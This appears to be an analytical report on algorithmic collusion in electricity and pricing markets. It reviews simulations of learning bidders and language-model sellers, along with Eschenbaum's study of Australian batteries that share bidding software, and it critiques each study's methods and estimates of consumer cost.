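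Market power does not quite explain the results in the third setting either. A seller that uses market power well has already chosen its most profitable bid. But when the researchers forced a generator to deviate, its profit rose and no competitor punished it, so its usual bid was apparently not the most profitable one. The learning program may not have finished learning. Or the better bid may not have been available to it, because it could choose only a slope, while the forced deviation could set the price of each step separately.

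The simple bids are also a more general limitation. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that simplified bids weaken the conclusions of electricity-market simulations. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou anticipate this objection, arguing that their restriction only makes collusion harder to find, so a positive result also holds for generators with more freedom. Those generators could still make the same bids, but they would also have more ways to undercut each other, and a program that learns with twelve separate prices might settle on a different outcome.

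Other features of the study probably made collusion easier. Because demand never changed within a setting, the price could fall only if another generator changed its bid. On a real grid, wind could also lower the price, and a program that mistook this for a rival's bid would start a needless price war. During training, the critics could see joint market information that competitors would not normally share, although each actor bid on its own afterwards. The three settings were the most suspicious of the 18, so two positive results out of three are weak evidence of how common collusion would be. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the results an alarm bell and not conclusive.

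### High prices from bad learning

A program can also keep its price high because it has never properly tried a lower one. Suppose battery B's program stores only a profit estimate for each price and counts only the current evening's profit. From experience, its estimate is €800 for a price of €140. Its estimate for €139 is zero, because battery A happened to be bidding €60 on the few evenings when B tried that price. Now A also bids €140, so €139 would earn B €1,580, but B's program still has the old estimate of zero.

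If each trial moves the estimate for €139 a tenth of the way towards the latest profit, the first trial raises it from zero to €158, far below €800. The estimate passes €800 only after seven trials. If the program tries that price once in a thousand evenings, this takes about 7,000 evenings, and if it stops experimenting sooner, it stays at €140 for good. B's program isn't avoiding punishment, because it has no memory and no concept of a threat.

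In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call this spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, a credible punishment supports the price. They compared two ways of experimenting in a market where two sellers offer the same good, a unit costs 1 to make and buyers pay up to 2. In the first, programs try random prices, often at the start and less often later. In the second, called optimistic initialisation, programs start by greatly overestimating what every price will earn. Each price a program tries earns less than expected, so it moves on to another. It stops trying new prices once its estimates look realistic.

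Without memory, programs that experimented at random almost always ended at a price of about 1.07, the lowest available above cost, while those with optimistic estimates ended at much higher prices. Programs with optimistic estimates also reached high prices when they had a memory but gave almost no weight to the future, so the threat of punishment could not be the reason. Programs that experimented at random, remembered one round and gave heavy weight to the future earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts. Calvano and colleagues conclude that genuine collusion exists and that spurious collusion comes mainly from a particular way of experimenting.

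Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, put more weight on learning mistakes as an explanation for collusion. They show that in a prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners without memory do not end up cooperating if they never stop experimenting, but can get stuck cooperating if their experimentation fades too quickly. In a simulated market where the programs choose quantities and remember one round, more experimentation also reduced cooperation, as did more advanced learning methods. Actor-critic programs did not settle into cooperation, and they consistently earned more than Q-learners when competing against them.

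A profit-seeking manager would then have no reason to pick the simple program unless they expected the rival to pick it too. Abada and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing an overly simple algorithm might itself be a sign of tacit collusion. Such a choice would be hard to use as evidence, since companies also choose simple software because it is cheap and easy to check.

Better learning algorithms do not always lead to competition, however. The generators that retaliated in the Danish simulation also used actor-critic algorithms, and Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which such algorithms learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners did. The studies differ in the market they model and in the memory and information they give the programs, and none varies all three together.

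### Batteries and car chargers

A battery earns money from the gap between low and high prices, so battery operators can collude by storing and selling less energy. Suppose the evening price is €100 above the night price, and every megawatt-hour that batteries move from night to evening narrows the gap by €1. Two competing batteries would each move about 33 MWh. The gap would shrink to about €33, and each would earn about €1,110. If each moved only 25 MWh, the gap would stay at €50 and each would earn €1,250. Consumers would pay more in the evening, although neither operator had offered energy at an unusual price.

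Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a small number of batteries that buy and sell a storable good, run by simple learning programs whose only information was past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than great sophistication, so their result gives more reason to worry about high prices than about clever programs. These programs had even less information than the Danish generators and still earned high profits.

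Paudel and Das (2024), in *Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition*, studied the price drivers pay to charge their cars. Two identical charging hubs, each with 150 fast chargers and a large battery, compete at a road junction in Tampa, Florida. The simulation uses real traffic counts and a year of wholesale prices from PJM. The hubs set their prices every hour, and drivers choose the cheaper hub if it has space. If only the more expensive hub has space, drivers sometimes leave without charging. The hubs buy electricity at prices they cannot influence, so the study concerns competition for customers, not bidding on a power exchange.

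In the main case, the hubs charged an average of 38% more than their cost of electricity. The abstract gives a collusion index of 0.14 to 0.45. The text reports medians from 0.18 to 0.45 for six combinations of learning methods, and about 0.6 when prices never cause drivers to leave. Paudel and Das call this a low to moderate level of collusion, while Darius and colleagues cite the same figures as "clear evidence" of moderate collusion.

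A high index is not enough to show collusion. Paudel and Das use a price equal to the cost of electricity as their competitive benchmark, but a hub with a limited number of chargers can price above cost without any coordination, because some drivers will find the other hub full. The same benchmark gave an index of 1 on the cold evening, when there was no collusion. They also did not force one hub to cut its price to see whether the other would retaliate. Their study shows that learned prices can be well above cost in a fairly realistic setting, but it does not establish why.

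### Programs that are not alike

In most of these simulations, every seller runs the same program with the same settings. Competing companies would probably use different programs or settings, and several studies suggest that such differences make high prices harder to reach.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that sellers with different learning settings have difficulty reaching an outcome in which they all earn more than under competition. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Q-learning with two neural-network methods in markets with two sellers. Q-learning led to higher prices, while the neural-network methods mostly came close to the competitive price. Prices tended to be lower still when each seller used a different neural-network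 method. In the charging-hub simulation, a pair with two different learning methods was also in the group with lower prices.

Grondin and colleagues also point out that companies could get around the difficulty by agreeing on their settings or by buying the same trained program from a third party. They cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that existing law covers both. They also show that a more complex program can bring back high prices by modelling the other sellers and exploiting patterns in how they respond.

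*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* found that outcomes varied greatly when humans and algorithms shared a market, because the humans followed different strategies. This finding matters for power exchanges, where manual traders still trade a substantial share of the volume.

### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid without any training in the market. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates a local market in which ten households with solar panels sell to ten others. A household that finds no partner can sell to the utility for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it for 20. GPT-5 mini made every household's bids, with its own last ten bids and rewards as input each time. Over 100 daily rounds, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents and was still rising at the end. Under a simple trial-and-error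 method, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

Lotfi and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium price of 15 cents. They explain that the sellers kept raising their prices slightly because the buyers would pay anything below 20 cents. The buyers' gain fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2, and the amount traded stayed high.

The price rise may not be collusion among the sellers. Supply and demand were exactly balanced in the simulation, so any price between 10 and 20 cents is an equilibrium, not only 15. If all twenty households name 18 cents, for example, nobody gains by changing alone, because a seller who asks for more finds no buyer and a buyer who offers less finds no seller. The models may have drifted from one equilibrium to another that is worse for buyers. The study did not test whether sellers would retaliate against a forced price cut.

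Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested the cheapest model from each of four providers in a four-seller market for ordinary goods. The models saw the prices of the last 20 rounds but could not communicate. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none, which would look like competition on the profit index alone, but their prices had drifted above the monopoly level and driven customers away.

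Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones. The outcome depended on which models took part. Gemini opened with the highest price and drew other sellers' prices up, while Claude lowered its price when its rivals did. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers did not always collude less than single-model groups. These findings contradict the simpler lesson from the reinforcement learners that variety protects consumers.

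Lee gives enough figures to check the repeated-game condition. Each seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price and 0.08 under competition, and a seller that undercuts to 1.50 while the others hold earns 0.34. If the punishment is permanent, the threshold for δ is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. But the models did not punish that reliably. Once a mixed market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. It kept its price up while its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. This looks more like one firm leading and others taking advantage than like firms deterring each other with the threat of price cuts.

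Something similar could happen in an electricity auction, where the battery that asks the high price risks selling less, while every other seller receives the higher price without taking that risk. Nobody has yet repeated this experiment with batteries or a uniform-price auction.

### What counts as collusion

Economists who define collusion as prices sustained by rewards and punishments would accept only some of these results as collusion. The two low-demand settings in the Danish simulation come closest to meeting that definition. Q-learners stuck at high prices would not meet it, nor would a generator behind a congested transmission line. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an argument by Hartline that some high algorithmic prices are better understood as the behaviour of one seller acting alone.

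Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove that two companies can reach nearly the monopoly price using pricing algorithms that contain no explicit threat, and that neither company can gain by switching to a different algorithm. They suggest that the narrow definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand to include such cases.

Consumers pay the same high prices whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long those prices are likely to last and what would lower them. If a bidding program is stuck on high bids, a competitor with better software can profit by undercutting it, and the program may not respond. A program that punishes undercutting would make that strategy unprofitable. Market power from a full transmission line ends when someone builds another line or battery in the right place. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a test that would flag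 both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn to retaliate, so a regulator would not first have to determine which kind a program is.

Data from real markets rarely establish whether algorithms are colluding. Assad and others found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Collusion would produce this pattern, but Grondin and colleagues object that such studies cannot separate collusion from the effect of better pricing models introduced at the same time.

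### Would a company use such a learner?

The amount of training needed is a serious reason to doubt that bidding algorithms would learn to collude in practice. The 100,000 rounds in the Danish simulation would take almost a year if a generator bid every five minutes, and more than eleven years if it bid hourly. The charging hubs trained for up to two million simulated days, or about 5,500 years. Deng and colleagues note that Q-learners often need hundreds of thousands of rounds before they collude. A real company would have to pay for its program's experiments during that time. In a simple game simulated by Grondin and colleagues, a program that experimented less and never fully settled had earned about 17% more after a million rounds than one that slowly found the best outcome.

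Seredyński and Tsaousoglou write that market participants increasingly experiment with learned bidding, citing Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries. But the autobidders in that study are optimisers, which do not learn from the profits of their own bids. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise finds little evidence that Q-learning, the method most of the research uses, is widespread in commercial pricing.

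Language models weaken the objection because they bid plausibly from the first round. The market that Lotfi and colleagues simulated moved above its benchmark within 100 rounds, or about three months of daily auctions. It is unclear whether power companies would trust such a model with their bids.

A company could also train its program in a simulator and use it in the market only after it has finished learning. The experiments would then require only computing time. However, the program would face rivals it had not trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites 2021 work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down and prices became competitive when algorithms faced new opponents. A program trained against copies of itself would continue to face copies only if competitors had bought the same product.

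## Does shared bidding software weaken competition between batteries?

In Australia, large batteries with different owners but the same bidding software sometimes hold back energy that their owners could have sold at a profit. Those sales would have lowered the price and reduced the earnings of other batteries on the same software. Eschenbaum found this pattern in actual bids in the National Electricity Market, whereas most research on algorithmic collusion in electricity relies on simulations. His 2026 study is a single working paper, and he estimates the cost to consumers at only about A$5.5 million a year. Over the same period, new batteries helped bring prices down.

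### The batteries and their providers

Eschenbaum tracked the bids and output of 52 batteries, along with the market price, at five-minute intervals from April 2025 to February 2026. The market operator, AEMO, publishes this data but not which software each battery uses, so he matched batteries to software providers by hand, using company filings, product pages and owners' statements. He matched 42 batteries, with a combined capacity of 6,640 MW, to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of these batteries (2,320 MW) and Fluence's Mosaic runs 10 (2,190 MW), together about two-thirds of the matched capacity.

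Each region of the market has its own price, so regional shares matter more than national ones. Tesla has 59% of the known capacity in Queensland and 57% in Victoria, while Fluence has 63% in New South Wales. Measured by the sum of the squared shares, the usual index of concentration, these three regions are about as concentrated as markets with two or three providers of equal size, and South Australia is about as concentrated as a market with five.

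Eschenbaum calls a link between a battery and its software confirmed if a public source names the software for that battery. He calls it probable if he has only indirect evidence, such as Tesla hardware, which usually comes with Tesla's software. Nine of Fluence's ten links are confirmed, but only seven of Tesla's fourteen are. In Victoria, four of Tesla's five links are probable. The data also don't show when an owner changes provider.

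### The July 2025 disclosure reform

A battery's best bid depends partly on how much energy its rivals have left. If most batteries in a region are nearly empty at 6 p.m., the price at 8 p.m. will probably be high, so a battery that still has charge can earn more by waiting. Owners had to infer their rivals' charge from past charging and discharging until 1 July 2025, when AEMO began to publish more data, including each region's combined state of charge (how full its batteries are) and the energy that batteries had available on the previous trading day.

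Eschenbaum used the reform to test whether batteries with the same software respond alike to the same new information. For each pair of batteries on each day, he calculated the correlation in their bid levels (where in the ten price bands each battery placed its energy) and in their rebid timing (whether they changed their bids in the same five-minute intervals).

| Pair of batteries | Bid levels before | Bid levels after | Rebid timing before | Rebid timing after |
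|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Rebid timing has the clearest link to software. Batteries using the same bidding software changed their bids at the same time even when they were in different regions, while batteries using different software hardly ever did, even in the same region. A shared update routine would explain this.

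Eschenbaum reports that after the reform, the gap in bid-level correlation between same-software pairs in one region and same-software pairs in different regions widened by 0.045. The correlation within a region barely changed, and the gap widened because the correlation across regions fell. His conclusion that the reform synchronised bids assumes that the correlation within a region would otherwise have fallen too. That is plausible, but the period before the reform covers only April to June, and the battery fleet was growing fast, so the set of pairs changed as well.

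The new data also seem to have helped owners bid more profitably. In a random sample of altered energy bids, an owner could have gained more than A$1 in 21.7% of intervals before the reform and in 8.8% after it.

### Why moving together is not collusion

Batteries that use the same bidding software can bid alike simply because they share an estimate of scarcity, even if each bid is best for that battery's owner.

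This can cost consumers money without any collusion. In Eschenbaum's model, each provider makes its own estimate of how scarce electricity is, and all its customers bid on that estimate. With K providers of equal size, a battery raises its bid by

ξ / (2β − d · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K))

for each unit by which its provider's estimate rises. Here ξ is how much more a battery can sell when scarcity increases by one unit, β is how much it loses in sales when it raises its own bid, and d is how much it gains when the average bid rises. The correlation between two providers' estimates is ρ.

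With ξ = 1, β = 1, d = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the response is 0.64 with ten providers, 0.68 with three and 0.83 with one. Bids respond more strongly when a provider is large because each customer can expect many other batteries to raise their bids in response to the same estimate.

When fewer companies provide the bidding software, bids rise further when electricity is scarce and fall further when it is plentiful, so the average price stays the same. Consumers still pay more, because they use more electricity when it is scarce. Suppose a region uses 5,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a quiet hour and 7,000 in a busy one, and the prices with ten providers are A$80 and A$120 per MWh. With a single provider, bids respond 30% more strongly, and the prices become A$74 and A$126. The average price stays at A$100, but the total bill rises from A$1,240,000 to A$1,252,000.

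The market data fit this model loosely. Where software is more concentrated, batteries using the same product bid more alike, and the region's average bid varies more during the day. But there are only four regions, whose bidding could differ for many other reasons, and Eschenbaum does not claim that concentration causes the pattern.

### Testing whose profit a bid serves

Eschenbaum cannot see what the software maximises, so he uses a four-step conduct test. He looks for profitable sales that a battery did not make and asks whose profit would explain why it did not make them.

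1. He estimates the value of stored energy, since energy sold at 6 p.m. is no longer there at 8 p.m. He works backwards from 10 p.m. and calculates what one more MWh in the battery is worth at each earlier moment. Between 3 and 10 p.m., the median was A$151 for a battery with little charge in a region with little charge, and A$38 for a well-charged battery in a well-charged region.
2. He alters one battery's bid. He takes 10, 25 or 50% of the relevant offer from just above the market price and moves it down to that price, so that the battery would sell more.
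3. He clears the market again with the altered bid and leaves all other bids unchanged. An open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program calculates the new price and every battery's output.
4. He compares profits before and after, including the value of the energy left in each battery. He does this for the battery's owner and for other owners who use the same software.

If the altered bid would have earned the owner more, independent bidding does not explain why the software passed it up. Joint profit might.

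For example, suppose that offering 1 MW more would earn the owner A$40 an hour, after allowing for the energy used and the lower price on the owner's other sales. The extra megawatt lowers the price by A$0.50 per MWh. A rival's battery on the same software is selling 100 MW, so it loses A$50 an hour. With a conduct parameter of λ, the software values the change at

40 − λ × 50.

Holding back makes sense only if this is zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.8. If the rival is selling 200 MW, it loses A$100, so a λ of 0.4 is enough.

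A single missed sale gives only a minimum for λ, and some missed sales are just mistakes. Eschenbaum therefore combines 49,481 altered bids from 19 batteries. All are from between 4 and 10 p.m., at moments when at least two owners on the same software had capacity near the market price. For each value of λ from 0 to 1, he squares the unexplained gains and adds them up. His estimate is the λ with the smallest total.

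### What the test found

The test measures a provider's share of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. When that share was between 30% and 70%, the estimated λ was mostly 1 and never below about 0.75 for both Tesla and Fluence. Shares were often in this range, including in 98% of evening intervals for Tesla in Queensland and 80% for Fluence in Victoria.

| Provider's share near the market price | Tesla: λ | Tesla: reduction in unexplained gains | Fluence: λ | Fluence: reduction in unexplained gains |
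|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

A λ of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. The altered bids nearly always cost rivals money, so giving more weight to rivals' losses nearly always reduces the unexplained gains, if only slightly. The estimate therefore tends toward 1 even where joint profit explains almost nothing, as in the first row. Eschenbaum acknowledges this and relies instead on the size of the reduction, so he reports an effect only above roughly 30%. Above 70%, there were too few cases with more than one owner to draw a conclusion.

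Even in the best case, accounting for joint profit removes only 28% of the unexplained gains. Batteries evidently passed up many profitable sales for reasons the test does not capture. Because the gains are squared, a few large ones also strongly influence the result.

The software may follow the same rule whether its provider is below or above the 30% threshold. In the worked example, a rival selling 50 MW would lose only A$25 from a sale that earns the battery's owner A$40. Software that maximised joint profit would therefore make the sale, and its bid would look the same as an independent one. It would hold back only if the rival sold more than 80 MW. A small provider's other customers will often sell too little for maximising joint profit to change the bid.

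### Is it really the software?

The best evidence that shared software matters comes from a placebo test. Any battery loses money when the price falls, so rivals' losses might seem to explain a battery's restraint whatever software the rivals use. Eschenbaum replaced the rivals on the same software with batteries of similar capacity that used other software and were also bidding near the market price. He drew 500 of these placebo groups for each software provider, and none of their losses explained the restraint as well as the real group's losses did.

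For Fluence, the real group reduced the unexplained gains by 9.7%, far more than the placebo groups' average of 2.1%. For Tesla, the figures are 19.6% and 13.2%, so about two-thirds of the improvement appears even with rivals on other software, and only the remaining third is specific to Tesla's customers.

Eschenbaum also tested whether the missed sales are obvious only in hindsight. If they were, they should be most common in bids the software submitted long before delivery, when the price was hard to predict. But the effect was strongest in bids from the last 15 minutes and disappeared in those more than an hour old. He also checked batteries with the same owner, where software should maximise joint profit. For Tesla, the test correctly gave a λ of 1. Fluence's customers rarely own two batteries in one region, so the check provides little evidence about Fluence.

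Hidden costs are harder to rule out. An owner may hold back because of battery wear, a warranty or a supply contract that Eschenbaum cannot see. In six of the eight groups with an effect, an extra cost of between A$8 and A$59 per MWh would explain the restraint just as well as joint profit does. He considers most of these costs too high because they exceed A$11, but that figure is how much his estimated value of stored energy shifts when he changes the precision of the calculation. It does not measure owners' actual costs. The lowest values in his estimates suggest that he assumes wear of only about A$1 per MWh. A battery that cost A$300,000 per MWh of capacity and lasted 6,000 full cycles would lose A$50 of its value with each MWh it sold.

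In the other two groups, both Tesla's, no wear cost per MWh can fully explain the restraint, because some altered bids raised the owner's profit without raising the battery's output. Wear would also not explain why the losses of rivals on the same software fit the bids better than the losses of other rivals do. But wear could still explain much of the restraint that joint profit does not.

Three of Tesla's Victorian batteries belong to one project, the Melbourne Renewable Energy Hub, but Eschenbaum lists two under Equis Energy and one under SEC Energy. If these firms had a stake in each other's batteries, restraint between them would be an ordinary effect of common ownership. He also lists both of Fluence's Queensland batteries under the same company, Akaysha, yet includes Fluence batteries in Queensland in a test that requires a rival owner. Akaysha's name may cover separate legal owners,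 but the list doesn't show them.

The test found no sign of bidding for joint profit in frequency services, which pay batteries to act as reserve. This does not rule out that the software weakens competition, because bids for these services had almost no effect on rivals' profits. Across all 2,804 altered bids, rivals' profits changed by less than A$5 in total, compared with A$559,000 for energy.

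### How software could end up protecting rivals

Eschenbaum's results could come from a provider that deliberately maximises its customers' joint profit, but software that learns from past prices could also arrive at similar bids by mistake.

Suppose ten equal batteries on the same software always increase their output by 10 MW at the same time, and the price falls by A$5. A forecast that tracks only one of them would attribute the whole A$5 to that battery's 10 MW, which is ten times its true effect. An optimiser using this forecast would calculate a large loss on the battery's own sales and limit its output. It would limit output about as much as software that counted the losses of all ten owners, even though it counted only one owner's.

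The placebo groups cannot rule this out, because batteries on the same software move together more than others do. Someone would have to inspect the software's forecasts and objective to find out. Neither explanation depends on the threats of retaliation that appear in simulated collusion.

### What it costs

To estimate the cost to consumers, Eschenbaum takes the altered bid that would have earned the owner most and multiplies the fall in price it would have caused by the region's demand. The median fall is A$1.28 per MWh, and one in ten exceeds about A$6. Scaled up to all evenings in the sample, the cost comes to A$4.6 million over 305 days, or A$5.5 million a year. Tesla's customers account for A$3.1 million of the annual cost and Fluence's for A$2.4 million. The market supplies very roughly 180 million MWh a year, so the average cost is about three cents per MWh.

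Eschenbaum calls the estimate conservative because he changes only one owner's bid at a time. If all customers of a provider bid independently, they would sell more and the price would fall further. The cost could also grow as more batteries connect to the grid. Batteries made up 46% of the 64,000 MW of projects waiting to connect in December 2025.

But the method could also overstate the cost. A battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less to sell at 8 p.m., and the estimate does not subtract any rise in the 8 p.m. price. The estimate also attributes too much restraint to shared software, because the appendix counts 896 cases towards the cost even though the rivals' losses outweigh the owner's gain in only 708 of them.

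The batteries gain little from holding back. In those 708 cases, the owners gave up sales worth about A$34,000 a year, and other owners on the same software kept about A$65,000 they would otherwise have lost. Most of the A$5.5 million goes to other generators, because everyone in a region receives the same price. A provider would have had little financial reason to design its software this way, so an unintended cause is more plausible.

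### The providers' view

Neither Tesla nor Fluence appears to have replied publicly to the study. However, Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), sent to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) in March, had already rejected the idea that bidding systems are prone to collusion or converging bids.

Fluence's main argument is about how its bidding software, Mosaic, works. Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, and an optimiser then works within the market rules, the battery's physical limits and the trader's settings. Fluence says reinforcement learning would be impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably respect such limits. This is a reasonable reply to simulations in which programs learn to collude by trial and error, but it does not answer Eschenbaum's finding. An optimiser can respect every physical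 limit and still give weight to a rival's profit, or rely on a forecast that exaggerates the battery's effect on the price. Fluence's denial that bids converge is also hard to reconcile with the timing of rebids in the Australian data.

Fluence also stresses that people control the bidding, since traders choose the price bands, set constraints and can enter bids by hand. It says that on several days of extreme prices in June 2025, many batteries changed their bids less often than usual and kept to narrower price ranges, which it takes as a sign of human control. Eschenbaum excludes six days with long price spikes, four of them in June 2025, so people could have taken over on those days without affecting his result.

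On ordinary evenings, software probably has more influence. Owners must fix their price bands by 12.30 p.m. the day before, and after that they can only move quantities between them. The effect Eschenbaum found is concentrated in changes made within 15 minutes of delivery, when a trader has little time to intervene. Still, the software may be carrying out a cautious strategy a trader chose earlier.

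Others in the industry point to competition between providers. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* describes relatively low barriers to entry and names newer rivals such as Optigrid and Hachicko. An owner who suspected that its software protected other owners could switch providers. But the forgone sales in Eschenbaum's count are worth only about A$34,000 a year across all owners, so few would notice. Tesla objected in an earlier submission that gas-fired plants also show the bidding traits people attribute to batteries. That may well be true, but Eschenbaum's result concerns competitors that share a provider, and it could apply to gas plants as well.

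### Lower prices and weaker competition at the same time

The regulator's findings on batteries are favourable. *One market into many* (Heynes, 2026) summarises the AER's 2026 market review, which found that wholesale prices fell at all times of day in 2025. The AER attributes the lower evening prices partly to new batteries, which added medium-priced offers, and partly to fewer extreme price spikes. Battery capacity rose from 2,200 to 6,100 MW during the year. Batteries set the price 16.3% of the time in 2025, up from about 1% in 2021, and replaced gas and hydro plants in that role. In Queensland, they set it in 25.5% of evening peak periods.

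Vorrath (2026), in *Significant shift*, likewise reports that more batteries and more diverse ownership of wind and solar plants are lowering prices and increasing competition. But evening and overnight prices were still well above their pre-2022 levels, and average prices were higher than in 2021 everywhere except Queensland.

These findings are compatible with Eschenbaum's because the two make different comparisons. The AER compares a market with many batteries to one with few, while Eschenbaum compares the batteries' actual bids with those they might have made independently. In this report's first auction example, the gas plant would set a price of €150 if there were no batteries. Two batteries that compete bring the price down to €60, and two that hold back together bring it down to €140. In the last case, the batteries lower the price by €10, but it is still €80 higher than if they had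 competed. The price effect in the Australian figures is far smaller, typically just over A$1.

Research on market power reaches a similar conclusion for batteries that act alone. Columbia Business School's *Battery Battles* describes a study by Besbes, Balseiro and colleagues, which finds that privately owned batteries can lower the cost of running the grid almost as much as a central planner could, even though they use market power. The study, *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets*, shows that such a battery discharges less than would be best for the system, delays some sales from the day-ahead to the real-time market and responds less to sudden demand. It measures the effect on system cost as a ratio between private and central operation and proves that this ratio always lies between 9/8 and 4/3, so the distortion is limited but never zero.

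Market power may matter more than shared software when supply is tight. Renew Economy's *Charge, discharge, dominate* argues that batteries are becoming the preferred tool for raising prices at such times. The six days that Eschenbaum excludes are the most likely to contain such episodes, so his estimate provides little evidence about them.

Shared software may also help new competitors enter the market. WattClarity says that the owner of a large battery without a bidding platform would need a big team of traders or lose out to rivals. A small company can buy the software instead. Fluence argues that batteries have shifted the market from a few large companies to many new entrants.

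That argument measures competition by the number of battery owners. In Queensland and Victoria, which account for 73% of the intervals behind Eschenbaum's result, bidding software is more than twice as concentrated as battery ownership. A new company that buys the region's dominant software may therefore add less competition than the number of owners suggests.

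## Do herding and tacit collusion make each other worse?

Herding and tacit collusion can in theory make each other worse. Programs that change their prices together can learn to keep them high, and withheld capacity can turn a synchronised rise in demand into a shortage. But herding can also break up collusion, because it makes prices harder to interpret and tacit collusion depends on sellers noticing when a rival has undercut them. Darius and colleagues claim that the two reinforce each other, but offer no model, simulation or data on the connection.

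### The argument for nested loops

Darius and colleagues describe the connection in one paragraph and a diagram. In their model, herding is the outer loop, and tacit collusion is an inner loop that runs while trend-following programs push the price up. Sellers' programs take advantage of the rise and follow each other's increases, which adds to the trend. The researchers call this "critical coupling" and expect it to make the market volatile, fragile and prone to sudden change.

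The argument that herding and tacit collusion make each other worse is strongest when the price is rising, because buyers who are chasing a trend mostly keep buying when a seller asks for more. When the price is falling, the two work against each other, because trend-followers sell and deepen the fall while colluding sellers keep their offers high and slow it.

Another difficulty is that a rush to buy tonight's power lasts minutes or hours, while the learning programs in the Danish simulation trained for 100,000 market rounds. Programs could hardly learn to collude during the rush, so they would need to have learned beforehand or follow a fixed rule, such as matching a rival's increases.

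Darius and colleagues also write that small disturbances can destabilise collusion. If so, a herding episode, which is a large disturbance, seems more likely to end collusion than to strengthen it.

They then extend the argument to a market with three types of program. Trend-followers buy when the price rises. Contrarians sell when the price is above their estimate of electricity's value and buy when it is below. Manipulators place small orders that look like the start of a trend, wait for trend-followers to push the price up, and then sell to them. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to be chaotic, with bubbles that keep forming and bursting in ways nobody can predict in detail.

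Whether contrarians would calm such a market depends on how strongly each group reacts. Suppose that in each period trend-followers move the price by 80% of its last change, and contrarians push it back by 20% of its distance from the true value. If the price rises €10 above the true value, it climbs to €17.60 above it within two periods, then returns to it in ever smaller swings. Without the contrarians, the price would settle €50 too high. But if the trend-followers move the price by 110% of its last change, the swings keep growing however strongly the contrarians push back. This simple calculation cannot produce chaos, and Darius and colleagues do not provide one that does.

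The manipulators are a separate problem from collusion. They profit at the trend-followers' expense and need no cooperation from a rival.

### Shared software as a common cause

Shared software can cause both correlated action and high prices, so the two can appear together even if neither causes the other. A hypothetical dataset covers 100 evenings in a region where all batteries run the same software and 100 in a region where they run different software products.

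| Region | Evenings | Synchronised action | High price | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Different software | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Within each region, high prices are just as common on synchronised evenings as on others. But a researcher who combined the regions would find high prices on 42% of the synchronised evenings and only 26% of the rest, and could wrongly conclude that synchronised action raises prices.

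The Australian data could mislead in the same way. Batteries running the same software changed their bids at the same time and also passed up sales that would have hurt the other batteries. Eschenbaum tests for these two patterns separately and does not claim that one leads to the other. Finding out would require changing only the timing, for example by adding a random delay to each battery's bid changes. If prices stayed as high as before, the synchronised timing was not keeping them up.

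### When sellers test prices together

Correlation itself can raise prices. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied programs that learn what to charge by testing prices but ignore their rivals' prices.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

10 − 2p + r

units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A seller that knows this formula and takes r as given earns the most at p = (10 + r) / 4. If both do so, they end up at 3.33, the competitive price. Each sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2.

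Now suppose the sellers do not know the formula and happen to test the same prices at the same time. When both try a price of 4, each sells 10 − 8 + 4 = 6 units, and when both try 6, each sells 4. Each program therefore estimates demand as 10 − p, chooses a price of 5 and earns 25. A single owner of both firms would also choose 5.

Neither seller fears retaliation. If one charged 3.75 while the other stayed at 5, it would earn 28.1. Neither seller discovers this because every time it has tested a lower price, its rival's price has fallen too, so cutting the price seems to win few customers.

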